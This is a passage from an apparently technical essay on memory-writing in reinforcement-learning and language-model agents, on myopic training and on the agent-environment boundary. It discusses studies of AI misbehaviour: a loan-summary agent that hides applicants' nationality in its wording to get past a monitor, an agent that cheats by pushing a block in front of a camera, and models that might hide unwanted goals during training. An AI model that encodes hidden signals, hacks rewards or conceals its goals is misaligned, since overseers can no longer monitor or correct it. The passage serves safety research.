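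To test whether agents leave the fading trails deliberately, one could show each agent an equally good trail left by another agent, as in context swapping. The agent could still read a trail, but its own marks would be of no use to it. This would be a cleaner test than erasing the trail, which would also change what the agent sees. If agents took detours to mark the route only when they would see their own marks again, the marking would be deliberate. Martin lists as an open question whether agents can intentionally create helpful artifacts.

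The answer applies to the whole training process, not just the learner inside it. If selection is strong enough, a population of learners with $\gamma = 0$ could pass this test for deliberate storage, even though each learner would fail it if trained alone.

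## How do language model agents use memory-writing actions, and how are the writes rewarded?

Language model agents use write actions to replace or edit the text they will read at the next step. Training usually rewards each write based on the result of the whole task, so the agent learns to store what will help it later. An overseer could instead score each write when the agent makes it, but the developers of this approach tested it only on a memory that lasts one step.

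### The parts of the agent

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. While the agent works, the model's weights stay fixed and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it needs from earlier steps has to be in the next prompt. A program around the model carries out its commands and builds that prompt. The parts correspond to those of the memory-augmented environment:

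| Memory-augmented environment | Language model agent |
|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | The model with its weights fixed |
| Observation | The newest result, such as a web page or terminal output |
| Memory contents | The text carried over from earlier steps |
| World action | A search, click or command |
| Write action | The output that replaces or edits the carried-over text |
| Update rule | The program that builds the next prompt |

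In many language model agents, a program adds every action and observation to the prompt and shortens the text when it gets too long. In the two systems below, the model itself chooses what to store.

### A new memory at every step

Hoy, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Context Management*, study an agent that matches the construction almost exactly. At turn $n$ it produces an action $a_n$ and a new memory $m_n$ together, with probability

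$$\pi(a_n, m_n \mid o_{n-1}, m_{n-1}, x).$$

Here $x$ is the task description, which appears in every prompt. The next prompt contains only $x$, $m_n$ and the newest observation $o_n$. This is free memory with parallel writing, and as with the cart's bit, the agent has to rewrite any information it keeps.

The model writes the memory before the action, so it cannot record an action it has already sampled. It can still coordinate the two by choosing the action while writing the memory. If it doesn't record its choice, it may have to infer from the next observation which action it took.

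Hoy and colleagues first tried this format on four existing models without further training, using the 89 command-line tasks of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | Solved with full history | Solved with rewritten memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.7% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 40.4% |
| GLM-5 | 34.8% | 29.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 64.0% |

The models read 76 to 84% fewer tokens in total, and no memory exceeded 1,403 tokens. Kimi K3's gain was one task. The other three models did worse, so they either left out something they needed or failed to use what they had stored.

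Hoy and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each task eight times. If attempt $i$ earns a total reward of $R^{(i)}$, its advantage is

$$A^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes all the tokens of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Memory tokens and action tokens receive the same advantage.

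One training environment is WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. A correct purchase earns 10, and partial matches earn up to 2. If two attempts earn 10 and six earn 1, the mean is 3.25 and the standard deviation is about 3.9, so the advantage is about 1.7 for the successful attempts and −0.6 for the others. In a successful attempt, a note about the right shirt size on turn 1 gets the same advantage as the purchase on turn 5, because the advantage doesn't shrink with the delay.

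A second training signal, distillation, applies only to the action tokens. A frozen copy of the original model receives the full history and scores each action the agent took. Training then pushes the agent hardest towards actions that are more likely given the full history than given the short memory.

| Training | 4B, correct purchases | 4B, turns with a changed memory | 8B, correct purchases | 8B, turns with a changed memory |
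|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 58% | 0% | 15% |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 13% | 32.8% | 9% |
| GRPO and distillation | 86.7% | 100% | 77.3% | 97% |
| GRPO with full history | 81.3% | – | 82.8% | – |

Each trained row gives the score of whichever checkpoint did best on the 128 test tasks, which overstates how well a checkpoint chosen in advance would do. The 8B model with both signals had fallen to 57.8% by the end of training.

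With GRPO alone, the agents usually left their memory unchanged. Distillation never scored a memory token, but it made the agents update their memory on almost every turn. Hoy and colleagues suggest that once an agent uses its memory better, GRPO also trains its writing more effectively. The earlier red and green light example is similar, because better writing adds little reward while the reader is close to guessing.

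Memory mattered less on a second set of command-line tasks, Endless Terminals. The untrained 8B model solved 21.0% of them with rewritten memory and 20.3% with the full history. GRPO raised the rewritten-memory score to 29.0%, and GRPO with distillation raised it to 32.0%. Hoy and colleagues point out that files stay in place between turns in these tasks, so an agent can look up what it failed to write down.

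An ablation removed GRPO to test whether distillation was enough by itself. The 4B model then solved none of the 128 WebShop tasks, and the 8B model solved one. Memory tokens had no direct training signal in this test, but the action tokens had also lost the task reward, so the result doesn't show how much of the performance came from training the writes. A cleaner test would withhold the task reward from the memory tokens only. Even then, training the action tokens could change what the model writes to memory, because the same weights produce both.

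### Editing the history

The agent in Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, keeps its history by default and has an extra action for editing it. Its context $H_t$ is a list of records, each with an identifier. A memory action names a set of records $I$ to delete and supplies a note $c$:

$$H_{t+1} = \{z_i \in H_t : \text{id}_i \notin I\} \oplus c ,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the note to the end. The agent picks either a task action or a memory action at each step, so this is separate writing. As in Adaptive Stacking, it chooses what to discard, but it can discard several records at once and put a summary in their place.

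At the end of an attempt, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.1 if it exceeded 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps. Memory actions count towards the 40 steps, but an agent that never deletes anything risks running out of context. Zhang and colleagues compute the advantage from the reward as GRPO does and apply it to the whole attempt, including the memory edits.

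Editing complicates training because, if the trainer processed an attempt as one long text, the model would calculate the probabilities of later tokens with the deleted records still in its context. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut the attempt at each edit and train on the pieces separately, each with the context that the agent had at the time. They give every piece the advantage computed for the whole attempt.

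Existing models often ignored the memory tool or used it over and over. Zhang and colleagues therefore began by fine-tuning their agent on 930 successful examples from a larger model that had received reminders to prune. Reinforcement learning followed, on tasks with one to three questions. They then tested a 14-billion-parameter agent on tasks with up to eight:

| Version | Accuracy, average over 2, 4, 6 and 8 questions | Accuracy, 8 questions | Average tokens used |
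|---|---|---|---|
| No memory actions | 0.514 | 0.393 | 193,000 |
| Memory actions, fine-tuning only | 0.553 | 0.493 | 94,000 |
| Memory actions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.591 | 0.543 | 82,000 |
| The same with a memory action every five turns | 0.582 | 0.516 | 70,000 |

The version without memory actions went through the same two training stages. It fell furthest behind on the longest tasks and did equally well on tasks with a single question. Reinforcement learning raised the average by 0.038, but it trained the agent's searching as well as its editing. Editing on a fixed schedule lowered the average by only 0.009, so the timing of the edits seems to matter less than their content.

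All edits in an attempt share one advantage, so a harmful edit is reinforced whenever the attempt succeeds anyway. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to assign credit to individual edits. The agent can also store falsehoods, as in the gravity domain. In one failed attempt, it searched for an American actress born in 1956 who had recorded the song "Something There". It found nobody, wrote down that the answer must be Toni Braxton, deleted seven earlier records and confidently gave a wrong answer.

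### Training only the writer

Experiments in which one model writes and another, frozen model reads give better evidence of what memory training adds. *Learning What to Remember* describes a writer that revises a short memory as it works through a scientific paper in chunks. The reader uses the memory and the current chunk to find the methods, tasks and datasets that the paper discusses and the relations between them. The scores below combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

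| Memory | Finding items | Finding relations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Untrained writer | 37.8 | 15.5 |
| Trained writer | 51.3 | 26.5 |

Training also shortened the average memory from 202 tokens to 43. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, trained a separate memory model that sends reminders to a frozen acting model. The average reward was 0.709 without memory, 0.693 with an untrained memory model and 0.734 with a trained one. This evidence is weaker because the numbers of solved tasks were close, at 56, 54 and 58 respectively. In both experiments, agents did slightly worse with an untrained memory writer than with none.

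The document experiment also varied how far ahead the credit for a write reaches. Let $F_{t,j}$ be the reader's score on chunk $j$ when it uses the memory written at step $t$. The full method credits rewrite $t$ with its effect on the current chunk and all later ones:

$$\sum_{j \ge t} \left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right).$$

A "myopic" version keeps only the term with $j = t$. An earlier rewrite's return still includes the gains of later rewrites, but storing something for later adds nothing to that return. Suppose a fact stored at step $t$ raises the score on the next chunk by $g$, and the writer keeps it. The gain credited at the next step is $F_{t+1,t+1} - F_{t,t+1}$, and the benefit cancels because both terms rise by $g$.

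Only the full method consistently beat having no memory. The horizon wasn't all that mattered, because a version that rewarded each write with the plain sum of current and later scores didn't consistently beat having no memory either. That version has the same expected gradient as the full method, but it also credits each rewrite for information already in memory.

### Stateless calls, long-term rewards

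The agents described by Hoy and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are not myopic across steps. Each call to the model is stateless, but training rewards a write based on everything that follows it until the end of the task, as with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). If a note on turn 1 makes success on turn 15 more likely, training on average favours writing it.

The writes depend on this reward. Within one call, errors at later tokens can adjust how the model processes earlier ones, as in the transformer experiments described earlier. Between calls, the memory is passed as plain text, and no gradient flows from the next call back to the choice of words. With $\gamma = 0$ and no separate reward for writing, all memories that lead to the same immediate reward would be valued equally, as they were for the agent with one bit.

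A language model doesn't start out writing at random, though. The untrained models in the Terminal-Bench test already took useful notes. Training at $\gamma = 0$ wouldn't push such a model to improve its notes, but the model might keep taking them.

### Rewarding a write by judgement

An overseer can give a write a reward of its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this kind of reward for actions in general. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent uses one step to set up a high reward that its designers didn't intend at a later step. The agent maximizes only

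$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may think far ahead but must not use the actual outcome. In training, Farquhar and colleagues split each attempt into episodes of one step, so later rewards never reach earlier actions.

For a memory write, this rule has a simple consequence. Since all writes tie on immediate reward, only the overseer's approval can favour one write $w$ over another for a given world action $a$:

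$$w^* = \arg\max_w\; r^A(o, m, a, w).$$

In the matching task, suppose the overseer gives a reward of 1 for writing the bit that equals the cue and 0 for writing the other bit. The agent learns to copy the cue, and the immediate reward at the next step trains it to read the bit. It then names every cue correctly, even though $\gamma = 0$. Writing the opposite bit each time would work equally well, but the agent doesn't learn to do that because the overseer rewards only copying.

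If the overseer wrongly approves of always writing 0, the agent's success rate stays at 0.5, and its later failures never change what it writes. Random mistakes do less harm, because an overseer who is right 60% of the time still gives the correct bit a higher average score if the errors are independent.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the overseer's approval of that action, but not later states or rewards. When the action is writing a note, the agent therefore has an incentive to make the note look useful to the overseer, even misleadingly so, but not to hide a code in it for its later self.

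The closest they came to testing the method on an agent that maintains a memory over many steps was an experiment on loan applications, with one write and one read. A language model first summarizes an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The data are biased so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

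The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

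The experiment shows that MONA can keep a hidden message out of a write, but not that approval can teach an agent what to store, because the monitor only penalized nationality and didn't reward useful content. The summaries were useful because the prompt asked for the relevant facts and the model could already write them.

In another MONA case study, the agent moves blocks on a grid and can push one in front of a camera to collect extra reward later. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA. The agent makes a lasting change to its environment rather than writing to a memory, but the incentive to prepare a later reward is the same.

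Immediate scoring alone does not give this protection. Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring each summary by how well a frozen model decided with it. The trained agent soon learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it. The frozen reader in *Learning What to Remember* scores writes in a similar way, so limiting credit to one step there would not make its score count as approval in MONA's sense.

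*MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It gives each memory an immediate reward based on how likely the model is to produce the known correct answer after reading it. It adds this to the advantage for the whole task, so the agent isn't myopic. But even with the immediate reward alone, a private code that helped the model would earn reward, whereas under MONA the overseer has to judge the note by reading it.

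If an overseer rewards each write without seeing how the task turns out, the agent gets no reward for storing a detail whose use the overseer doesn't foresee, which limits what it can learn. The overseer would also have many writes to judge, since agents in the Terminal-Bench test wrote between 19 and 33 memories per task on average.

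## Which description decides whether the system is myopic?

Whether the system is myopic depends on the definition of myopia as well as the description. Counting the memory as part of the agent or as part of the environment doesn't change the system's behaviour or training, so the choice can change the verdict only if the definition refers to the agent's outputs. In the delayed matching task, where the agent must name a cue that has disappeared, the verdict changes for one of four systems, a recurrent policy that learns from immediate reward with gradients passing through its hidden state.

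### Four things "myopic" can mean

Researchers apply the word to a system's objective, its training, its reasoning or its behaviour, and these don't always go together.

An objective is myopic if $\gamma = 0$. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger call an agent with such an objective "time-limited myopic". They hope that myopia can rule out AI systems that deceive their developers during training, because one can view such deception as giving up reward now to get more later.

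The effect of setting $\gamma = 0$ depends on how long a step is. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the policy could act on. If a designer scored the write and the answer together as one step, the reward for naming the cue would be immediate, and training at $\gamma = 0$ would favour informative writing. Farquhar and colleagues also describe *M-step myopia*, which counts rewards up to $M$ steps ahead and none after that. If the question comes ten steps after the cue, all writes score the same at $M = 9$ but not at $M = 10$. Discounting with $\gamma > 0$ has no such cutoff. At $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 0.001 of its full value.

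Training is myopic if earlier outputs get no credit for later reward. Abram Demski's (2019) *Partial Agency* describes this as optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others. In the red and green light example, the same policy writes and reads, but training at $\gamma = 0$ improves only the reading and treats the agent's writing as part of the environment.

Demski's own example is a supervised learner whose answer to one question could make a later question easier. If that answer is less accurate, training discourages it. The later gain reinforces whichever parts of the network exploited the easier question, which needn't be the parts that made it easier. Demski allows that the same parts might do both, but considers this fragile.

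A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position can also appear where it is useless. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*. They trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and estimated what had led it to encode squares that didn't affect the next move. On their scale of influence, the 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for later predictions that read the hidden state and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing. Cutting the gradient between steps therefore stops training from adjusting earlier calculations for later use, but later errors can still change those calculations through the shared weights.

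Xu and Hubinger call reasoning myopic if it disregards the future, though they admit that nobody has defined myopia precisely, and they warn that myopic training may not produce it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives an example in which a model trained only to predict the next move in a chess game reasons about the opponent's reply, because doing so makes its prediction more accurate. Conversely, the cart can learn its four rules through non-myopic training, at $\gamma = 0.9$, but following them involves no reasoning about the future.

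Behaviour is myopic if the agent never gives up reward now for more later. Farquhar and colleagues say that myopic training only removes the incentive for multi-step schemes. A model might still carry one out because of a character its developers instilled in some other way.

### Four systems on the matching task

The plain matching task can't test for myopic behaviour, because storing the cue carries no penalty. A modified task could give the agent two ways to sacrifice immediate reward at the cue step. It can press the button described earlier, which lowers its immediate reward by 0.1 and doubles the later reward, or it can store the cue and take a penalty of about 0.1.

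| System | Objective | Training, if memory is part of the agent | Training, if memory is part of the environment | Learns to pay for storing? | Learns to pay for the button? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written bits, $\gamma = 0$ | myopic | myopic | myopic | no | no |
| Written bits, $\gamma = 0.9$ | not myopic | not myopic | not myopic | yes | yes |
| Recurrent, immediate reward, full gradients | myopic | myopic | **not myopic** | yes | no |
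| Recurrent, immediate reward, gradients cut | myopic | myopic | myopic | no | no |

Reasoning has no column because none of these small policies thinks about the future, so all four would count as myopic.

Only one pair of training verdicts differs. If we treat the hidden state as part of the recurrent agent, the agent's only outputs are its world actions, which get no credit for later reward. If we treat the hidden state as an external memory, every update is a write, and writes do get credit for later reward. The entry for the objective is then misleading too, because $\gamma = 0$ applies only to the training of world actions.

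The earlier two-weight network, which stores the cue $c$ as $z = uc$ and answers correctly with probability $\sigma(ku)$, shows why the recurrent agent pays for storage. Fix the reading weight at $k = 2$ and charge $0.1u^2$ at the cue step for the size of the stored number. If gradients pass through both the charge and the hidden state, training maximizes

$$\sigma(2u) - 0.1u^2 ,$$

which peaks near $u = 1.02$. The network then gives up 0.10 at the cue step and raises its chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.88. If the designer cuts the gradient at $z$, only the charge acts on $u$, which shrinks to zero.

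No discount applies along this path. The network would accept the same penalty for a question 100 steps later, as long as its hidden state kept the number and the gradient reached back that far. An agent that writes bits at $\gamma = 0.9$ stops accepting a penalty of 0.1 once the delay exceeds 15 steps. A recurrent policy with a nominal discount factor of zero can therefore be more far-sighted about its memory than a writing policy with $\gamma = 0.9$, even though it would not press a button whose reward comes one step later.

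### Leave the boundary out of safety claims

One response is to make safety claims only about behaviour or incentives. The two-way translation supports this because the two versions of a policy behave identically, and no test of the finished system could show which description is right.

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) explains that value functions, and which policy counts as optimal, depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. The expected return of a fixed policy doesn't, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. Many learning algorithms also behave the same wherever one draws the boundary, if the function they use to estimate values stays fixed.

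Jiang's smallest example lasts one step, so $\gamma = 0$. Two situations are equally common, and the only available action gives a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. A learner that cannot tell them apart estimates the action's value at 0.5. That estimate is correct if the two situations count as one state, but wrong by 0.5 each time if they count as two. A standard formula for the learner's guaranteed reward gives 0.5 under the first description and −0.5 under the second, even though the learner has only one action. The matching task has the same structure when the bit is always 0. Answering "1" is then worth 0.5 given what the agent reads, but 0 or 1 given the cue.

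By this standard, "all writes have the same action value" is a poor safety claim, because writes have no action values when the memory is treated as part of the agent. "Further training will not teach the system to give up 0.1 reward to store the cue" is a better claim, because it has a truth value under both descriptions.

Observed behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is myopic. Suppose two agents copy the cue perfectly, one because it learned to at $\gamma = 0.9$ and the other because its random starting rule at $\gamma = 0$ happened to be correct. No record of their actions distinguishes them. If training continues with the penalty for storing added, the second agent stops copying while the first goes on. Xu and Hubinger add that any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal. A behavioural claim therefore has to cover what the system would do if the rewards changed. For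 a system that is still learning, that depends on how training assigns credit to its actions.

### Credit depends on what counts as an action

A designer could reply that the boundary matters in practice because it determines what the algorithm treats as an action. At $\gamma = 0$, the recurrent agent with full gradients learns to store the cue, but the agent that writes bits doesn't. Moving the memory into the environment and then running a standard algorithm changes what the system will learn, whatever the translation proves about finished policies.

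Caspar Oesterheld shows in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that both kinds of credit can exist inside one model. In his example, a shared component $f$ processes an input, a component $g_1$ outputs a first number, and $g_2$ outputs a second. For the input 10, the correct numbers are the tenth and eleventh Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. Suppose $g_2$ is too weak to compute 89 by itself. Then $g_1$ could help by answering 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that $g_2$ would only have to add 34 and 55. Training doesn't favour this trick, because the weights of $g_1$ are updated only to reduce the error in the first number, and the extra decimals increase that error. In Oesterheld's set-up, $g_2$ also receives the true first number during training instead of $g_1$'s output.

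The shared component learns from both errors. If its capacity is limited, training will sacrifice some accuracy on the first number to improve accuracy on the second. The shared component's output resembles the recurrent agent's hidden state, and the output of $g_1$ resembles a bit written at $\gamma = 0$.

This argument is right about credit assignment but overstates the boundary's role. The two recurrent systems in the table have the same boundary but learn different things, because the designer cut the gradient in one of them. The algorithm's code determines how it uses later errors. The boundary is a good guide to this only because most software treats actions and hidden states differently.

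### Each step as a separate agent

A third approach treats each step as its own agent, which reads a message from its predecessor and leaves one for its successor. We then ask whose reward each agent maximizes. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent at the cue step maximizes only its own reward, so it is indifferent to which message it leaves. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it maximizes its own reward plus 90% of its successor's. In the recurrent system with full gradients, it chooses the message to maximize only its successor's reward and the button press to maximize only its own. This approach describes the odd row of the table without our having to decide where the agent ends.

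Parts of the literature already use this picture. Farquhar and colleagues explain that their method works because the agent at one time is indifferent to the results of the same agent at a later time. Wu and colleagues define a myopic transformer in a similar way. If each position $i$ had its own weights $\theta_i$ and its own loss $\ell_i$, the model would be myopic when

$$\theta_i \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \ell_i(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_{i-1}, \theta')$$

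for every $i$. Each position does the best it can for itself, given what the earlier ones do. This is an equilibrium in a game with one player per position.

In the matching task, the player at the cue step neither gains nor loses from its message, so both copying the cue and always writing 0 satisfy the definition. The best myopic system is therefore perfect, and the myopia gap is zero. But training at $\gamma = 0$ has no tendency to find that system. If storing the cue reduces the reward by even 0.01, copying is no longer an equilibrium. The best myopic system then gets a reward of 0.5, while the best system overall gets 0.99. So when players are indifferent, a small gap shows that a good myopic solution exists, but not that myopic training would reach it.

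Demski considers whether partial agents are groups of full agents that hold each other back, and finds this only a little true. He objects that this view treats the full agent as the basic concept, when partial agency may be more natural. The objection doesn't seem to be a problem for a two-step task, because we can describe a player that minimizes a single loss without any further theory of agency.

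A more serious difficulty is that separate agents may still cooperate. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives a reward of 1 to whoever presses it and reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that doesn't know which step it is in, and expects the others to choose as it does, loses $10p$ on average by pressing, where $p$ is the probability that it is past step 1,000. It refrains if $p$ is above 0.1. A memoryless agent that sees the same thing at every step is in this position. In an episode of 1,200 steps, $p$ is about 0.17, so it would not press. If it counted steps in its memory, it would know that it was early and would press, so here memory makes the agent more short-sighted.

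To prevent such cooperation, Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent always betrays copies of itself and never doubts which step it is in. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, is the obvious candidate, but they think an agent that follows it would have reason to turn itself into one that cooperates, because cooperators do better in many situations.

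### The textbook rule for the boundary

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary between agent and environment is "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, and so is the calculation of reward, even if it happens inside the robot's body.

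By this rule, free bits seem to belong to the agent, since it can set them to any value it likes. Peshkin and colleagues would then be right to count the bits as part of the agent, rather than part of the environment as Toro Icarte and colleagues do. A buffer that accepts only real observations would belong to the environment, because the agent can't fill it with anything else. So would a bit that flips by accident 1% of the time, because the rule requires absolute control, though it seems odd that such a small fault should make that difference.

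However, the rule implies only that whatever the agent can't control is outside, not that everything it can control is inside. The agent's control is also delayed, because it can choose the bit it will read next but not the one it is reading now.

Applying the rule also requires knowing what the agent's actions are. A trained network's hidden state follows from its weights and inputs, but so does every bit that a deterministic policy writes. The bit looks freely settable only because the designer listed both of its values as actions. Sutton and Barto say that choosing the states, actions and rewards determines the boundary between agent and environment in practice, and that the boundary can lie in different places for different purposes. They also allow purely mental actions, such as deciding what to think about. If the designer lists writes as actions, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did,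 the memory they change is part of the environment. The rule therefore restates the designer's choice and can't be used to check it.

Orseau and Ring (2012) put memory outside the agent because something else might tamper with it. Their paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, assumes that a real agent's memory is in its environment, so the agent controls its memory only as far as it controls its surroundings. It describes an environment that keeps restoring the same memory and rewards the agent only when it does something other than what it did at the second step. A deterministic agent always reads the same memory, so it repeats the same action and gets no reward. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses between them at random gets the reward half the time. This is a good reason to count a vulnerable memory as part of the environment, but it concerns reliability, and even a tamper-proof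 memory could carry information to a later step.

Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations may shift as the agent learns to control its surroundings. If we use that distinction to judge whether the agent is myopic, our verdict could change during training even if $\gamma$ and the gradient path stay the same.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a reference frame. A frame determines where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. The cart's bit is like the stick. If we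 place the bit outside the agent, the agent is a fixed table of four rules that never adapts, but if we place it inside, the agent responds differently to the same stretch of track after picking up its load.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a good frame. Their argument doesn't make every claim about the system arbitrary. Whether the recurrent agent "sacrifices" anything when it stores the cue may depend on the frame, but in any frame the agent accepts 0.10 less reward at the cue step and would stop doing so if the designer cut the gradient.

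### When memory outlasts the episode

Some safety arguments let the agent care about the future, but only until the episode ends. This limit relies on each episode starting independently of how the last one ended, which is how Sutton and Barto define episodes. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski calls an episode a period over which we *assume* that rewards are self-enclosed, and says that an animal can't divide its life into such unrelated parts. The assumption is false if a memory survives the reset.

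Suppose a goal is on the left or the right and moves after every ten episodes, when a bell rings. In each episode, the agent can give up 0.1 of reward to look at a sign, and then earns 1 for choosing the correct side. The agent can't see the sign when it chooses, so it writes what it saw to memory. If the designer clears the memory after every episode, the agent must look each time and earns $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ between moves. If the memory persists, the agent needs to look only once and earns 9.9.

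Training never credited an action with reward from another episode. Writing the note and later skipping the sign each increased reward in the episode where the agent did it. The agent's objective still covers only one episode, but its knowledge now lasts for ten.

To see what training leaves out, let $J(\pi, \eta)$ be the expected return of one episode when policy $\pi$ starts with memory contents drawn from $\eta$. With a reset, $\eta$ is fixed. Without one, the contents are whatever the policy left behind, so $\eta$ becomes $\eta_\pi$, and changing the policy changes the long-run return per episode by

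$$\frac{dJ}{d\pi} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta}\,\frac{d\eta_\pi}{d\pi} .$$

Training that credits each episode separately follows the first term and ignores the second, which is the kind of neglected channel Demski describes. The two terms can conflict. Suppose ordinary notes now fade at the end of an episode, and writing a permanent note reduces reward by 0.2 more than writing an ordinary one. Within a single episode, the permanent note has no benefit to offset this reduction, but over ten episodes it raises the total reward from 9 to 9.7. An engineer who compares agents by their average score over many episodes is measuring $J(\pi, \eta_\pi)$, so choosing the best agent can favour permanent notes even though training discourages them.

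Xu and Hubinger deliberately broke the same assumption with their original button, which gives a reward of 1 now and subtracts 10 from the next episode's reward. Always pressing it gives an average reward of −9 per episode in the long run, compared with 0 for never pressing it. When a reader questioned whether an action should affect another episode's reward, the reply was that breaking the independence of episodes can reveal non-myopia that would otherwise stay hidden. If episodes are independent, an agent's actions can't affect the next episode, so its behavior can't show whether it cares about that episode's reward.

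Clearing the memory restores the limit only if nothing else survives the reset. A language model agent may leave files behind, and any learner keeps its weights. Xu and Hubinger's concern about deception is that a model that reveals unwanted goals in one episode may receive a large weight update afterwards, so a model that aims to preserve those goals has a reason to hide them. Clearing the external memory doesn't remove that reason, because training carries weight changes from one episode to the next.
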